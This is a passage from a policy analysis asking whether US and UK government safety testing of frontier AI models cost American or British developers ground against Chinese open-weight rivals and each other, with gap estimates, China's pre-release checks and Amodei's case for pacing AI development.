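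Leaving Britain out could also make the American review slower. The two institutes have shared work on some earlier models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If CAISI had to do the British share of the testing as well, it might take longer or skip some tests. Other American agencies could do some of this work, so the effect would depend on how many people the government assigned to it.

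A short American head start would avoid most of these problems. If the Americans tested alone for five days and the British then joined them, the British would finish their usual eight days of testing well before a 30-day American review ended, so the launch date would stay the same.

### The December deadlines

The administration's AI task force also has a nonbinding accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3, the task force's chairs and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December and set up internal controls on model safety by agreed deadlines.

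Neither of these commitments, as Political Wire describes them, sets a waiting period before release or requires an auditor's approval, but they could still affect launch dates. An auditor who receives a model only when it is nearly finished could delay the release if the developer decides to wait for the results. One who starts during development could find problems while engineers still have other work to do, and might shorten the final round of testing. The hiring deadline is December 31, so launches from September to November can't show which effect is more likely.

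## Did testing cost American or British developers ground against rivals?

American developers probably lost very little ground because of testing. By most estimates, the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the leading American ones by two to seven months in 2026, while the US government's two known interruptions lasted about two and three weeks. An American company risked losing more ground to other American companies, which are often closer behind. There is no evidence that testing set back a British developer.

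### How far behind are Chinese models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as each open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

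The gap in cyber ability is wider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best models from four months earlier. In the institute's 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

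Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, used the research group Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability. It found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months, but thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out and still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

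| Estimate, all 2026 | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

A model can be close to the frontier in general ability but further behind at hacking. American models' cyber abilities also jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Open-weight models may have been slow to make it, which would help explain why the October estimate is at the top of the institute's range.

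The measured gap also depends on the date chosen, because it grows every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on October 23. Counting from that day, the gap was 52 days.

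The size of the measured gap depends on the benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Willison also cites another index from the company whose scores Raschka used. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

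Raschka's method counts a closed model only once the public can use it, although he points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the government holds back a record-setting model for two weeks, the measured gap can shrink by two weeks even though the company's technology is no worse. The method also doesn't subtract interruptions after a launch. Ergo's 177 days run from Fable 5's release on June 9 and include the 19 days when nobody could use it.

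### Two or three weeks against a gap of months

GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited preview began, and customers lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. The table shows each period as a share of the gap.

| Size of the gap | 13 days | 19 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out) | 20% | 30% |
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3) | 14% | 20% |
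| 4 months (lowest cyber estimate) | 11% | 16% |
| 7 months (highest cyber estimate) | 6% | 9% |

These percentages probably overstate the ground lost. They are based on the assumption that a company falls a day behind for every day the public can't use its model, which is wrong if its research continues. They also count all 13 days of the GPT-5.6 preview as government delay, though OpenAI might have spent some of them on testing anyway. Adding the two periods together would be misleading, because they affected different companies and overlapped by five days.

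An effect this small would be hard to see in the data. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. That 31-day difference between two models from one company is longer than either interruption.

Events after June don't suggest a lasting Chinese gain either. In July, analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon* (Shen, 2026) thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks". But *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes the next two months as bleak for Chinese developers. They released smaller, faster models that attracted little attention, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3.1 Pro then closed much of the gap in late October.

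Some people blamed the lull on American measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. 佘 disagrees, because Moonshot improved Kimi while those measures were in force. If distillation does help Chinese developers, though, delaying an American launch also delays when they can start copying the model.

Competition among American companies is tighter. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The interruptions of 13 and 19 days were about 31% and 45% as long, so they were not trivial by his standard. But the government intervened against OpenAI and Anthropic within two weeks of each other, which limited how much either could gain from the other's interruption.

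### When does a late launch slow research?

A company can keep using a model while the public waits for it. OpenAI's researchers were working with GPT-5.6 before its release, so the public delay may not have slowed their work.

A long enough delay would eventually hurt research by reducing the revenue that pays for computing power and staff. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability. A developer loses less revenue when a customer postpones a purchase by two weeks than when the customer signs a year's contract with a competitor.

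A developer also loses user feedback during a limited preview. Interconnects suggests that closed developers could gain a technical advantage by training models directly on users' responses, and about 20 companies in a preview can supply far fewer of these than the general public. The loss from a short preview is probably small, because the developer still gets feedback on its older models.

Limits on internal use would do more harm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI doubles the speed of research, staff who went without any AI for 30 days would lose about 15 days of progress.

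In practice, they would still have the previous model, so they would lose much less. In the earlier invented example, where a new model made staff 20% faster than the old one did, a 30-day ban set research back by five days.

The Fable 5 case is the clearest example of the government restricting use inside a company. The export controls covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so they could have slowed research as well as sales. Anthropic has not said how much work it lost.

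### Developers with and without testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024. Google DeepMind and xAI did not sign until May 2026, and Meta was in neither group. If the agreements had substantially delayed launches, OpenAI and Anthropic might have released fewer models than the others. The table counts each company's main launches in 2025, based on its own announcements, and excludes small and specialised models.

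| Developer | CAISI agreement in 2025? | Main launches | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Google | No | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | 3 |
| xAI | No | Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 | 3 |
| Meta | No | Llama 4 | 1 |

The two companies with agreements released more models, and their models were not behind in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score.

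This is good evidence against a large slowdown, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The government had reason to approach OpenAI and Anthropic first because they were already among the leaders. The two companies may have launched models often because of their customers, their computing power or their habit of selling small improvements as new models. Without the agreements, they might have launched even sooner.

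The count is also too crude to detect a short delay. A company that releases five models a year releases one about every 73 days. If each came out a week late, the year's total would probably still be five.

The companies also don't divide neatly into tested and untested. Google gave UK AISI access to some models without an agreement with CAISI, and a CAISI agreement doesn't mean that the centre tested every launch.

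### China's own checks before release

Chinese developers must meet their own government's requirements before they offer an AI service to the public. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The company must also file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

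Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company prepares for the assessment by writing at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

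These checks can take a long time. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, but did not open it to everyone until August 31, after the government approved it. Baidu was still improving the product during those 168 days, so the review can't account for the whole wait, but the wait was far longer than either American interruption.

The Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese vetting is much more burdensome than Trump's order is therefore plausible for chatbots in China, but the burden matters less for competition abroad. China's measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't restrict internal research and may not delay the release of weights to foreign users. A Chinese company could wait months to launch a chatbot at home while foreign developers were already using the same model.

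### Britain

Few British companies could lose ground because of testing. The main frontier developer based in Britain is Google DeepMind, which belongs to the American company Alphabet. UK AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, and there is no sign that the institute's early access to Gemini 3 delayed that model. No evidence connects Gemini's weaker position in much of 2026 to British tests.

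Britain has debated for years whether to make testing compulsory. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. Later that year, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. Testing was still voluntary when Anthropic left UK AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

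The main argument for a legal duty to provide access is that Britain can't rely on developers' goodwill. A law could also set a deadline for testing. If developers had to provide a model eight days before launch and could release it when the time was up, the test itself would add at most eight days, or none if they needed that time for other work anyway. A duty to wait for the institute's approval would put no limit on the delay.

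A law also has risks for Britain. American developers could launch at home first and leave British customers waiting, which would hurt British businesses that use AI more than it would hurt the developers. Washington might also object. If it repeated its September request that Americans test first, a company subject to a British law could face conflicting demands from the two governments.

### Why small delays could still matter

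Small delays can add up if each one also postpones work on the next model. If every launch came 13 days late and pushed back work on the next model by 13 days, a 93-day lead would be gone after eight launches, or 16 months for a company that releases a model every two months. If work on the next model starts on time, every launch is still 13 days late, but the lead shrinks by only 13 days in total. The GPT-5.6 preview looks more like the second case, because OpenAI's researchers kept using the model.

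Uncertainty may hurt developers more than the lost days. Fable 5's customers learned that a product could become unavailable overnight. UK AISI notes that open-weight models give users "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate", and they are often cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Foreign businesses that already found the price attractive now have another reason to switch. The figures above don't show how many did so after June.

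Any delay from testing would most benefit rivals that don't face the same rules. The federal framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so Moonshot and Z.ai avoid the American review, and so does Amazon for Ergo. American officials seem less worried about this than the critics. In The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the brief curbs on Anthropic's models as a way to keep infrastructure safe, and he thought the United States could keep its lead.

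### Amodei's case for going slower

Some people in the industry think losing a little speed is worthwhile. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development.

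The proposal would give the government much more power than the June order does. Officials could block a training run inside a company as well as a release, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). Amodei wants a defined procedure so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secretive, as critics commonly said the government's actions in June were.

Anthropic has already slowed down by choice. It postponed the start of training for its next models, planned for November, by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help build later models. The Straits Times notes that this is well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends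 for the industry.

The six-week postponement is more than twice as long as the Fable 5 interruption and about 45% of Raschka's 93-day gap. It may also lose more ground per day than a late launch, because it delays the next generation of models. If Amodei is right that the time will make those models safer, some delays for caution are not a net loss. But Anthropic chose this delay and how to use it, whereas it fought the withdrawal of Fable 5 and thought the reason for it was poor.

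Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's argument that, even without such a freeze, the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees on this point but considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

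Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that bind all American developers. If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses ground to OpenAI and Google, and a law would make them slow down too. The law would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai, so he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China.
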